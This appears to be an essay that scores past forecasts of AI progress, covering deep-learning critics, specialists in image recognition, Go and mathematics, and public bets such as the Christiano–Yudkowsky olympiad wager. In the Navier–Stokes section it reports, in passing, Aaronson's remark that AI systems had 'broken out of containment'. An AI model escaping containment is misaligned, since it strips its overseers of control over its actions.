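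Marcus's clearest miss was in mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, forecast the kind of progress in mathematics that arrived in 2026, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, names Schmidt as one of the few people who predicted it. Todd himself had put the chance of such progress by the end of 2027 at 7%, an estimate he now calls "woefully off". His Brier score is about 0.86, close to the worst possible. Marcus can't be scored because he gave no number, but "pure fantasy" suggests a probability below Todd's.

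Marcus accepted the results when they came. In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, in May 2026, he described OpenAI's solution of the unit distance problem as "clearly impressive". On 7 October, the day after OpenAI released solutions to hundreds more problems, he wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026) that the new system might be a real step towards AGI, or might be a clever use of synthetic training data and the proof language Lean, "with no generality whatsoever". He said nobody could tell which, because OpenAI had not disclosed the system's design, its training, its failure rate, or whether it used Lean during the work or only to check finished proofs.

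*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) supplied some of the missing facts on 10 October. The release covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had given the model, a failure rate of roughly 91%, and only 42% of those 372 came with a complete Lean proof. Each problem took about as much computing as three hours of an ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscription, so OpenAI hadn't simply set thousands of agents on every problem until something passed the checker. These facts count somewhat against Marcus's sceptical reading but don't rule it out, because the model could have practised with Lean during training.

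By 22 November Marcus had largely settled on that reading. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026), he called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but expected little to follow from it, because Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, had guided Claude for months. The two had also relied on Lean and mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that has no equivalent in medicine or business. Marcus compared the result to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, which amazed everyone but didn't generalise to much else.

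The comparison with Deep Blue is weak in one respect, because Deep Blue only played chess, while Claude is a general-purpose model that people also use to write software and edit prose. Marcus's point about checking is much stronger, and close to Hinton's reason for expecting mathematics to come early: a model can test its own work in mathematics, but nobody can check a business strategy that way. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that methods based on checking would help mathematics more than other fields, and so far they have. But this prediction doesn't excuse the verdict on Schmidt, because someone who expected mathematics to benefit most had more reason than other people to take a bold forecast about it seriously.

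In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who agrees with Marcus that these methods work where answers can be tested. But Yudkowsky draws nearly the opposite conclusion, because he thinks AI research is itself one of the testable fields. If he is right, progress in testable fields alone could still speed up progress in all the others. Proving more theorems won't resolve the disagreement, which is largely about how much valuable work a computer can check.

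### Mitchell

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute and a former doctoral student of Hofstadter's, wrote about his fears in a 2019 book, years before he made them fully public. She did not come to share them, and in the same book she judged human-level AI to be very far away. She has mostly avoided giving dates and has instead studied whether AI systems' high test scores show the abilities people infer from them.

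A model can get the right answer because its training data contained the question, or because it found a shortcut that works only on that test. Mitchell looks for this by changing the test. In one set of experiments, she and Martha Lewis took letter puzzles such as "*abc* becomes *abd*, so what does *ijk* become?" and rewrote them with a scrambled alphabet. People did nearly as well as before, while GPT models got much worse. In 2025 she and her colleagues gave o3 and other reasoning models puzzles in the style of ARC and asked them to state the rule they had used. When given the grids as text, some models matched or beat people on the answers. But the models' rules relied on surface features more often than people's did, and captured the intended idea less often.

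A benchmark score alone would not have shown that difference. Mitchell's claims about mechanism are also unusually easy to test. They would be refuted if a model stated the intended rules as often as people do, or handled the scrambled alphabet as well as they do. Her findings are less useful for predicting what AI will achieve. A system that relies on shortcuts should fail more often in unfamiliar conditions, but her experiments don't estimate how often those failures would stop it from doing valuable work, and o3 outscored people on some of the puzzles where she found shortcuts.

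### What the critics foresaw

The critics were right about reliability. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis warned in 2020 that GPT-3's text was fluent but not reliably true. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026), Marcus still listed "not make stuff up" among the things people do better than machines. He added that AI had met approximately none of the ten challenges he set in 2024. Even in mathematics, Leech and colleagues found that three of OpenAI's October proofs had already been withdrawn and 14 more had needed repairs, although they consider this normal for research at the frontier.

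Marcus also has a reasonable case on scaling. Besides training on more text, the makers of the models behind the 2026 results added reinforcement learning, long chains of reasoning and tools such as Lean, a symbolic system of the kind Marcus wanted. But GPT-6 Astra could write down the rules of a game without anyone building symbolic reasoning into it.

To forecast when a capability will arrive, researchers must correctly identify what is missing and estimate how long it will take to supply. The critics focused mostly on what was missing and tended to assume a long wait, much as Bengio had when he believed that deliberate reasoning needed new ingredients. Companies found workable substitutes within a few years, and some of the flaws mattered less than expected. For example, a mathematician can use a model that fails on nine problems out of ten if she can tell which answer is right.

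### Have the critics moved the goalposts?

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, describes a "neverending shell game" in which AI sceptics deny that AI will do something, then say nobody ever denied it, then name a new feat that would really change their minds. He wrote this a week after AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. He counts himself among those who were wrong about where AI was heading.

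Critics can have good reasons to narrow a claim after a surprising result, because such results often expose an ambiguity that nobody had noticed. The change is more likely to be an honest clarification if the critic stated the narrower claim before the result, or if that claim rules out something that might still happen. If neither is true, the critic has retreated to a claim that no future result could contradict.

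ARC Prize kept to its earlier standard when it did not declare that AGI had arrived after GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score in September 2026. In December 2024, when o3 beat the first version of the benchmark, Chollet said that this was not yet AGI. He said he would accept that AGI had arrived once nobody could devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. His position can therefore be proven wrong, if designers run out of such tasks. They may be running out, since the first version lasted about five years and the third about six months. The condition's one real weakness is that it depends on how hard the designers look for them.

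De Toffoli and Duede's response to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, does worse. It argues that a proof must be intelligible to people and give them insight. Its introduction calls this a "radical new definition", and the definition appeared only after computers had checked a proof too long for anyone to read. Before November 2026, anyone who asked whether AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis meant a valid derivation. AI has proved it by that standard, and changing the meaning of "proof" afterwards is a retreat. The new position can at least be tested, because a short AI proof full of new ideas would meet the definition. Mathematicians had the same argument in 1976, when a computer helped to prove that four colours are enough for any map. They could regret how little that proof taught them and still agree that the theorem was proved.

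## Specialists on their own tasks: image recognition, Go and mathematics

In the three best-documented cases, most computer-vision researchers, Go players and mathematicians overestimated how long machines would take to do a particular task in their field. These specialists seem the natural people to ask for such predictions because they know what the task demands, whereas the critics of deep learning argued mostly from what neural networks lacked.

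### Image recognition

Before 2012 few vision researchers made dated predictions, but their choice of methods showed what they expected. They wrote programs that measured hand-designed features of a picture, such as the directions of the edges around a point, then trained a fairly simple classifier on the measurements. Neural networks had read handwritten digits since about 1990, but most of the field doubted that they would work on ordinary photographs. Early in 2012 LeCun complained publicly that reviewers for the main vision conference had rejected a neural-network paper with record results on standard tests.

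Jitendra Malik, a leading vision researcher at Berkeley, was one of the doubters. According to later accounts, Hinton asked him what would change his mind, and Malik proposed PASCAL VOC, a benchmark with 20 kinds of object. Hinton objected that it had too few labelled pictures to train a large network, and they settled on ImageNet, whose yearly contest offered 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. They had agreed on a test in advance, which the two sides in most later disputes about AI have not done, though neither man gave a probability for the outcome.

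The contest counted an answer as right if the correct label was among a program's five guesses. The winning error rate was about 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet, built by Hinton's students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, got 15.3%. The runner-up, which used hand-designed features, got 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. Anyone extending the trend would have expected an improvement of two or three points, but AlexNet's was more than ten.

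At the contest's workshop that October, researchers argued about how much this proved. The ImageNet task was to identify what a picture contained, while PASCAL also required programs to draw a box around each object, and a network that did the first well might not be much use for the second. In November 2013, Malik and three Berkeley colleagues reported that a network trained on ImageNet and adapted to PASCAL had beaten the best previous detection score by more than 30%. By then most of the leading ImageNet entries were neural networks too, and the field had replaced its main method in little over a year.

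AlexNet's basic design dated from the 1980s. The main changes were graphics processors, which trained the network in under a week, and a much larger set of labelled pictures. Vision researchers had good evidence that neural networks did poorly, but it came from training sets of a few thousand pictures. They blamed the networks rather than the small training sets, a mistake that knowing more about vision would not have corrected.

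### Go

In May 2014 *Wired* asked Rémi Coulom, whose Go program Crazy Stone was one of the strongest in the world, when a machine would beat a top professional on equal terms. "I think maybe ten years," he answered, adding that he did not like to make predictions.

He had decent grounds for guessing that programs would need ten years to match professionals without a handicap. A weaker Go player may start with extra stones on the board, and that March Crazy Stone had beaten the professional Norimoto Yoda with four of them. Programs had also needed four to beat professionals in 2012 and 2013, so by this measure they had not improved in two years.

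Go was difficult for computers because its positions were hard to evaluate. A chess program looks some moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches with a formula that largely counts the pieces. Go stones are all identical, and a stone's value depends on the whole board, so nobody had managed to write such a formula. Go also has about 250 legal moves at each turn, against about 35 in chess. In 2006 Coulom had partly solved the evaluation problem with a program that finished many half-random games from a position and counted how often each side won.

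AlphaGo kept Coulom's kind of search but guided it with two neural networks. The policy network learned from about 30 million positions in strong players' games to give each legal move a probability, which let the program ignore most moves. The value network learned from AlphaGo's games against itself to estimate the chance of winning from a position directly. Looking six moves ahead along every legal line means 250⁶ sequences, or about 240 trillion. If the policy network leaves ten moves worth considering at each turn, a million sequences remain, and the value network can judge where they end without playing out the rest of the game. (AlphaGo averaged its judgement with the result of one fast simulated game.)

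The first strong sign that this would work appeared in December 2014, seven months after Coulom's estimate. A team from Google and the University of Toronto, which included Sutskever, reported a network that picked the expert's move 55% of the time without any search. A network can treat a Go board as a picture 19 points wide and 19 high, so the technique that Go programs lacked had existed in image recognition since 2012. Coulom knew better than almost anyone how far search could take a program, and his estimate was probably sound for programs that relied on search alone.

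Lee Sedol made a different error in predicting the result of his March 2016 match against AlphaGo. He had looked at the games from October 2015, when the program beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0, and judged it to be well below his own level. He predicted that he would win 5–0 or perhaps 4–1. On the eve of the match, after DeepMind explained how AlphaGo narrowed down its moves, he was less sure of 5–0. AlphaGo won 4–1.

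There is no reason to think Lee misread the October games, but AlphaGo trained for another five months before the match, and a human professional of Fan's strength could not have become the best player in the world in that time. During the match, several professional commentators took AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game for a mistake. The policy network had put the chance of a human playing there at about 1 in 10,000, but the search selected it and it turned out to be very good. Lee said afterwards that he had thought AlphaGo merely calculated probabilities, and that this move convinced him it was creative. Some of AlphaGo's quiet moves late in a game also looked weak, because the program was giving up points to make victory more certain.

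### What mathematicians expected

For years, AI researchers and forecasters had predicted when AI would reach milestones in mathematics, through a bet on the mathematical olympiad, forecasts for the FrontierMath benchmark and a survey question on unsolved problems. Working mathematicians made such predictions less often, but some of their statements are specific enough to check.

The best prediction came from Terence Tao, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles. In a 2023 essay, he wrote that he expected the AI of 2026, used properly, to be a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research. He was right about the year, and by that autumn models had gone further than he predicted and were finding proofs largely on their own. But their proofs could still be trusted only if a computer checked them.

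Lance Fortnow studies computational complexity, the theory of how much computing a problem requires, and writes the blog *Computational Complexity* with Bill Gasarch. In 2022 he pointed out that machine learning failed at long sums, and he thought it was a long way from his dream of an AI that could fill in the details of one of his papers and verify the proof. In the post *Our Days Are Numbered* (January 2025), he expected systems that verify well-written proofs in the "near future". He returned to the 2022 passage in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (November 2026) and admitted that he had failed to imagine AI finding the proofs itself within five years. He had expected machines to learn to check proofs first and to discover them much later, as a student does.

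Gasarch has a longer record on one problem, the Unique Games Conjecture. If true, it means that for a whole family of optimisation problems no fast method can get closer to the best answer than methods already known. He first expected somebody, human or machine, to prove it by 2011. In 2016 he changed the date to 2026, and in 2026 he changed it to 2046. OpenAI released a proof in October 2026. In Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), Gasarch says that his last forecast was literally right but really wrong, because in January he had been thinking of 10 to 20 years. The proof did come before 2046, but he had not expected it within the first ten years.

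In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, bet $750 against $250 that no AI would by 2030 write, on its own, a paper as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the top journals. The bet made sense only if he thought the chance of an AI doing so was below 25%. He conceded in August 2026, just after OpenAI announced ten new results. No AI had yet met the terms, but he expected one to meet them very soon.

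In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, Litt explains why he underestimated the models. In 2025 the models already had far more mathematical knowledge than any person. A human with that much knowledge would almost certainly be doing excellent research, but the models weren't, so he concluded that they lacked something important. Some of the missing abilities were much easier to add than he had thought, and others were unnecessary because the models could compensate with abilities that were already superhuman. He had also assumed that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, but the models' good work that summer covered only a small part of what mathematicians do.

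Some mathematicians were uneasy well before the famous problems were solved. In April, the month before the unit distance result, Bessis (2026) wrote in *The fall of the theorem economy* that he was "stunned by the timeline". The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* was published on 2 June with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union. It had 16 authors and 11 pages, according to 北京日报's *16位数学家发布《宣言》* (2026). The declaration cautioned against taking AI's output at face value, because current systems produced plausible arguments that were unreliable or wrong and hard to tell from real proofs. It added that formalising a proof in a language like Lean did not fully solve the problem, since somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematicians meant.

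The declaration gave no date by which AI would or wouldn't do anything, so that autumn's results did not refute it. Its caution about informal proofs held up fairly well. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that by 20 November several AI results without Lean certificates had been withdrawn, but none with one. The declaration's statement that mathematicians could choose whether and how to adopt AI in their research became outdated sooner, because four months later a company solved hundreds of their problems without waiting for them to choose.

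### From Navier–Stokes to the Riemann hypothesis

Days before Tao's lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians on 24 July, Anthropic's Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim in algebra, with a counterexample short enough for a tweet. Howlett reports in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse* that Tao called the situation "a very confusing mess" and spoke of a crisis in mathematicians' values and practices. In the lecture, Tao asked why people do mathematics at all, rather than whether machines could do research.

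OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed on 8 September. It ran to 166 pages, cost at least $15 million in computing, and built on an approach recently developed by two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The proof requires a smooth outside force acting on the fluid and leaves open the case with no force. Fortnow's first reaction, in Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), was to call it an incredible accomplishment.

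Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, recalls that twenty years earlier he and even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI systems broke out of containment and solved Millennium problems. Both had now happened. He describes his view as the sceptical position of 2006, updated for the facts of 2026, and adds that he no longer expects anyone to need him to prove a theorem.

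Aaronson stated in advance what would change his mind and kept to it, which is a good habit. But setting such a condition doesn't involve estimating how likely it is to be met, and someone who waits for it will revise late. Aaronson himself dates the first signs to AlphaGo, ten years earlier. If AlphaGo made it more likely that a machine would solve a Millennium problem, he should have raised his estimate by the same amount in 2016.

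Three days after the announcement, Tao (2026) and 24 other Fields medallists published a joint declaration on mathematics and AI. They described a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and their field, according to Howlett, in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist at Cambridge and the Collège de France, did not sign, and explained why in Gowers (2026), *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, which also appeared on Tao's blog. Gowers had thought about machine mathematics for much longer than most of his colleagues. In an essay of 2000 he asked whether mathematics would exist in 2099, and took seriously the possibility that computers would by then have replaced mathematicians. By the autumn of 2026 he was on the advisory group that recommended OpenAI's next release. He and Tao disagreed about how to respond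 to the companies. A year earlier, eminent mathematicians could still have seriously disputed whether any response would be needed.

That release came on 6 October. By OpenAI's count, it contained solutions to 372 problems, 63% of them complete and another 27% covering special cases. Leech and colleagues note that 90 of the 372 problems are on an AI-compiled list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. Olle Häggström, a Swedish probability theorist, writes in *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event* (Häggström, 2026) that the release included at least five solutions to problems in percolation (the study of how fluids or connections spread through random networks) that he had worked on without success in the 1990s and early 2000s.

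The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture was in the same batch. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist married to Aaronson, had worked towards a proof for most of her career. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), he prints the messages she sent him while reading the new proof. She had always believed, correctly, that the conjecture was true, though many colleagues did not. But the proof used a strange recursive code she had never seen, rather than either of the two standard ones, and she called it "alien craziness". She still suspected that a code she had in mind would give a more natural proof.

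Specialists had views on whether many of these statements were true, and such views are forecasts of a kind. Aaronson's posts, together with the standard assumptions of his field, give a rough scorecard:

| Question | What specialists had expected | What AI proved |
|---|---|---|
| Can solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations break down? | Many had lately suspected so | Yes, with an outside force |
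| Can random choices save a program much memory? | Almost nobody thought so | No |
| Is the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on quantum speed-ups true? | Its authors thought so | Yes |
| Is the Unique Games Conjecture true? | Opinion was divided | Yes |
| Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n* to what power? | Many were confident of 2 | 9/4 |
| Can a yes-or-no oracle make any quantum operation fast? | Most thought not | Yes |
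| Does the satisfiability problem take exponential time? | Most assumed so | No |

The majority was wrong on the last three. Even allowing for the extra attention that surprises get, this is a poor record for opinions that many people held very confidently. Aaronson had doubted that the matrix exponent was 2, simply because nobody had a strong argument for it. He was also right about the conjecture that he and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009, and joked in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) that people should listen to him more. But he had forecast only that the conjecture was true, which had no bearing on whether or when a machine would prove it.

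On 19 November, someone at a dinner asked Aaronson whether AI was still several years from proving the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. He told them not to be sure of such things any more. In October, AI had proved that none of these zeros lies further than 3/8 from the line, which already gave most of the hypothesis's consequences for number theory. The next morning, Aaronson woke to the news of Alpöge's proof. He had not predicted it, but the October result had led him to decline to give the usual answer, despite people's 167 years of failure to prove the hypothesis.

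### Aaronson and Fortnow on P versus NP

With the Riemann hypothesis proved, both men regard P versus NP as the greatest problem left. It asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Nearly all specialists think the answer is no, written P ≠ NP. Proving this requires showing that no fast method exists, including those nobody has thought of. Such results, called lower bounds, are much harder to get than new methods, because a single example is enough to prove that a method exists.

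In the last week of November, AI systems proved two lower bounds that specialists had wanted for decades. On the 23rd, Anthropic and then OpenAI settled Valiant's conjecture from the 1970s, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that researchers had long treated as an easier problem to try first. The conjecture concerns the permanent, which is computed from a table of numbers like the determinant but without the minus signs. The proofs show that the arithmetic needed for an *n*-by-*n* permanent grows faster than any fixed power of *n*. The next day, OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is at least 9/4, which matches the exponent achieved by the method it had published in October.

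Aaronson treats whether P ≠ NP is true and when it will be proved as separate questions. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), he says his confidence that P ≠ NP was 97%, fell to 95% when AI refuted the assumption about satisfiability, and rose to 96% after Valiant's conjecture. The drop to 95% is larger than it looks, because it cut the odds from about 32 to 1 to 19 to 1. He changed his mind much more about when a proof will come. On 25 November, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026), he wrote that he felt in his bones, for the first time ever, that a proof was "not far".

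Fortnow had seen the same results. On 3 December, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he wrote that he still believes P ≠ NP and still expects no proof in his lifetime, "by man or machine". He argues that nobody really understands computation, and that researchers cannot even explain why neural networks work as well as they do. A proof would have to show that no possible setting of a network's weights solves an NP-complete problem, and then do the same for every other efficient algorithm. He sees no good approach to start from, and compares setting language models on P versus NP to getting many cavemen to work together on reaching the moon. A month earlier he had given up predicting what AI would prove next, but made an exception for P versus NP, which he thinks needs techniques that AI won't invent by itself.

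A reader, Patrick, objected in a comment on the post that AI might soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months. If so, Fortnow could be confident that no machine will find a proof in his lifetime only if he were about as confident that people could not find one in several hundred years. Few specialists would be that confident, since many problems that looked hopeless have been solved in less time. Patrick's example is the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, which also required ruling out every possible arrangement and was proved with methods that did not exist when Kepler stated it.

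The objection is strong, and Fortnow's argument from the lack of an approach has another weakness. When specialists see no promising route, that is some evidence that people won't find one soon, but it didn't stop the AI systems in this case. Ketan Mulmuley had built a research programme, geometric complexity theory, aimed at the permanent, and the AI proofs did not use it. As far as Aaronson could tell after a day, the proofs compress the problem in an intricate way and finish with diagonalisation, one of the oldest techniques in the field.

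Aaronson's reasoning has a gap too. The matrix result shocked him because he had never expected such a lower bound to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. If the two are about equally hard, a proof of P ≠ NP should be close. But perhaps the matrix bound was easier than he thought, in which case its proof is much weaker evidence that P ≠ NP will soon be proved. The bound for the permanent leaves similar room for doubt, because it rules out polynomial growth but is still very far below the roughly 2ⁿ steps that the best known method takes. He was also relying on intuition during the most astonishing week his field has had, which may have skewed his judgment.

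Neither man gave a probability and a date, so their forecasts can't be compared using Brier scores. Fortnow made the bolder claim. He is in his early sixties, so "my lifetime" probably means two or three decades, while AI went from the unit distance problem to the Riemann hypothesis in six months. His doubt is reasonable for the models of December 2026, but extending it to every system built in the next twenty-five years repeats the mistake he has admitted making in 2022.

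### What knowing the task is good for

The specialists knew how difficult their tasks were for people, but not for machines. Litt inferred from the models' failures that they lacked what a human mathematician would need, and Lee judged AlphaGo's progress by how fast a professional improves. In both cases the machine succeeded by other means. Malik, by contrast, was judging a method rather than a human skill, and he went wrong by relying on its earlier results with much less data.

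Difficulty for people is of some use in predicting what AI can solve. Anyone who had predicted "not this time" for each of the 4,000 or so problems behind the October release would have been right on more than nine out of ten, but could still have been badly calibrated. A mathematician who gave every problem a 1% chance should have expected about 40 solutions, and there were about 234, even counting only complete ones. Each forecast would have looked sensible on its own, but together they were too low by a factor of nearly six. Nobody looking at a single speciality, with a dozen of the problems in it, would have noticed.

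Specialists have also been right to doubt outsiders' predictions. When Hinton predicted that radiologists' skills would be needed for only about five more years, he knew far more about neural networks than they did, but the radiologists who doubted him knew how much of their job lay outside reading scans. Knowledge of a task helps most in cases like this, where an outsider mistakes part of the work for all of it. It also helps specialists judge which intermediate results matter. Aaronson understood the importance of the October theorem on the zeros, which a forecaster who didn't know number theory would probably have missed.

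The better forecasts in mathematics came from people who had this knowledge and were also following what AI systems could do. Tao made his forecast for 2026 after experimenting with the models of 2023. After conceding his bet, Litt made a new forecast in September in *A beginning for mathematics* (Litt, 2026). He noted that three years earlier AI systems could not reliably add two numbers, and that they were now resolving major open questions on their own. He found it hard to imagine the trend lasting another year but forecast that it would, and the Riemann hypothesis was resolved ten weeks later.

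## Bets and dated scorecards

Litt conceded his bet in August 2026 under terms he had agreed to seventeen months earlier. Interviews rarely provide such a fixed record. Hinton and Bengio, for example, described their old views only after giving them up. A bet or a dated list of predictions is written before the outcome is known, so readers can see who was wrong. The stakes of a bet also show something about what the bettor believes, as Litt's 3-to-1 odds did, unless the bettor has some other reason to bet.

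### The olympiad bet

In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who disagreed about how abruptly AI would advance, were looking for a near-term question on which they would give different odds. They had trouble finding one, and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly six-problem contest for school students. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, provided it was built before that year's contest. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. The two staked their reputations as forecasters rather than money.

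Christiano's 8% was itself a revision of an earlier estimate. On the Manifold prediction market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he recalled his snap judgement that 2025 was totally out of reach. He changed his estimate within a week, without any new AI result, after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. In some years four solved problems are enough for gold, and a program can grind through some problems that people find hard. He had competed in the olympiad himself, and he blamed his first reaction on a tendency to overrate the difficulty of tasks in one's own field.

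He also wrote down in advance how a gold medal would change his forecasts, which few forecasters do. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to about 40%. His probability of a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes very quickly from roughly human level to far beyond it, would rise from 30% to 50%. If gold had an 8% chance, then by the rule about averages, four olympiads without it should have lowered his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 23.7%.

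In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a language model had scored 35 points out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, exactly the threshold for gold. Both models solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth, the hardest. The olympiad's graders marked Google's answers and three former medallists marked OpenAI's, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025). Christiano confirmed that he had lost the bet on gold, though neither model had solved the hardest problem, to which he had given a 4% chance.

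Shortly before the contest, he had written that public progress in mathematics was near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. By 2026 his forecasts had moved much further than one olympiad could justify. Yudkowsky thought the olympiad tested only a small part of his large disagreement with Christiano. In his clearest comment on what the bet could show, from 2022, he stressed that they had settled on it only after he had named several other events, such as the world economy doubling within four years, that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own.

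The bet may have tested even less than that. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything they had solved. Epoch calls this bad luck. If one of the first five had been harder, Christiano could have won against the same models. Still, the bet left out part of what surprised him. He had thought that if an AI won gold, it would probably be a traditional theorem prover in an easy year, but the winners were language models writing proofs in ordinary prose.

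In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt had his doctoral student Alexander Wei, who later led OpenAI's olympiad effort, predict AI's progress in mathematics by July 2025. Wei predicted a score of 30% on the MATH benchmark and thought everyone else was too optimistic. Minerva passed that score in June 2022.

### How far one result should move an observer

Suppose an observer trusted Christiano and Yudkowsky equally before the result. She should multiply her odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability one forecaster gave to what happened divided by the probability the other gave:

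new odds = old odds × P(gold, by Yudkowsky) / P(gold, by Christiano) = 1 × 0.16 / 0.08 = 2

The gold medal moves her odds from even to 2 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favour, or from 50% to 67%. Without it, the ratio would have been 0.84/0.92, and her odds would have moved to about 1.1 to 1 in Christiano's favour. Yudkowsky stood to gain a lot from an unlikely event and lose a little otherwise, so a single win by the bolder forecaster looks more impressive than it should.

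Yudkowsky and Christiano both thought gold unlikely, but Yudkowsky's forecast was closer. His Brier score on the question is about 0.71, and Christiano's is about 0.85. A reader who posted an estimate of 30% under Christiano's announcement scored better than both.

Another reader objected that a factor of 2 was far too strong and suggested about 1.05. Christiano largely agreed, because each man had thought about the question for only a few hours. What people want to know is whose general picture of AI is better, and the two numbers may have had little to do with that. Say the observer thinks there is a 90% chance that they were just guesses. In that case gold was equally likely whichever picture is right, at perhaps 12%. Only in the other 10% of cases do the numbers follow from the pictures. The ratio is then

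(0.9 × 0.12 + 0.1 × 0.16) / (0.9 × 0.12 + 0.1 × 0.08) ≈ 1.07

and her trust in Yudkowsky's picture rises from 50% to less than 52%. The factor of 2 is right for comparing two forecasts of the olympiad. It is much too large for comparing two theories of how AI will develop.

### Caplan's exams

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, gave ChatGPT his autumn 2022 midterm in labour economics, and it got a D. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan explained that he expected little improvement because, by his estimate, at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver. Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, bet him that by 30 January 2029 an AI would get A's on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms. Caplan had won all his earlier public bets, according to The Guardian's *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023).

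Three months later GPT-4 took the same exam and scored 73 out of 100, an A and the equivalent of fourth place in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan admitted to surprise and "no small dismay". He first suspected that OpenAI had trained the model on his blog post about the D, but friends who knew the field told him there was no new training data. His next exam was a better test because it was for an entirely new course, so there was no earlier version the model could have seen. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan (2023) called GPT-4 "the real deal" after it got the highest score in the class.

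Caplan changed his view quickly, and he did more than most people to rule out the explanation that would have let him keep it. His original argument had a flaw before GPT-4 exposed it. A technology can fall far short of its promoters' promises and still pass a midterm, so knowing how often promising technologies disappoint is little help in judging this bet.

One strong exam result did not settle the bet, which requires five A's. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett graded the labour exam himself and wasn't sure that GPT-4 was good enough to win. The choice of examiner also mattered. An economist at the University of Rochester reported in *GPT-4 Fails Economics* that the model scored 4 out of 90 on questions from his finals. If Barnett had bet on those exams, the sceptics would have seemed to be right in spring 2023.

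### Marcus's wagers

In May 2022 Elon Musk tweeted that AGI would arrive by 2029, and Gary Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it wouldn't, according to *Timeline of AI timelines*. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) raised the offer within days in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. When Musk predicted in 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025, Marcus challenged him again. According to Marcus's *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, an investor offered to bring the stake to $10 million. Musk took up neither offer, which is weak evidence about his beliefs because someone so rich has little to gain from either sum.

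Marcus did find an opponent in Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI in October 2024. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to one of Marcus's. A panel of judges will decide. Marcus's count of approximately none so far is hard to square with the mathematical results of 2026:

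| Task | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Convert published proofs into a form a computer can check | Very probably done, given the Lean proofs of 2026; the test is 20 papers out of 20 |
| Make a paradigm-shifting, Nobel-level scientific discovery with little human help | A strong case since the Navier–Stokes proof, if mathematics counts as science |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Done for the simple games of ARC-AGI-3; open for commercial ones |
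| Follow a new film and answer questions about it | Within reach; depends on how many errors the judges allow |
| Do the same for a new novel | The same |
| Write short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions | The same |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | The same |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | The same |
| Write Pulitzer-level books | Not done |
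| Write Oscar-level screenplays | Not done |

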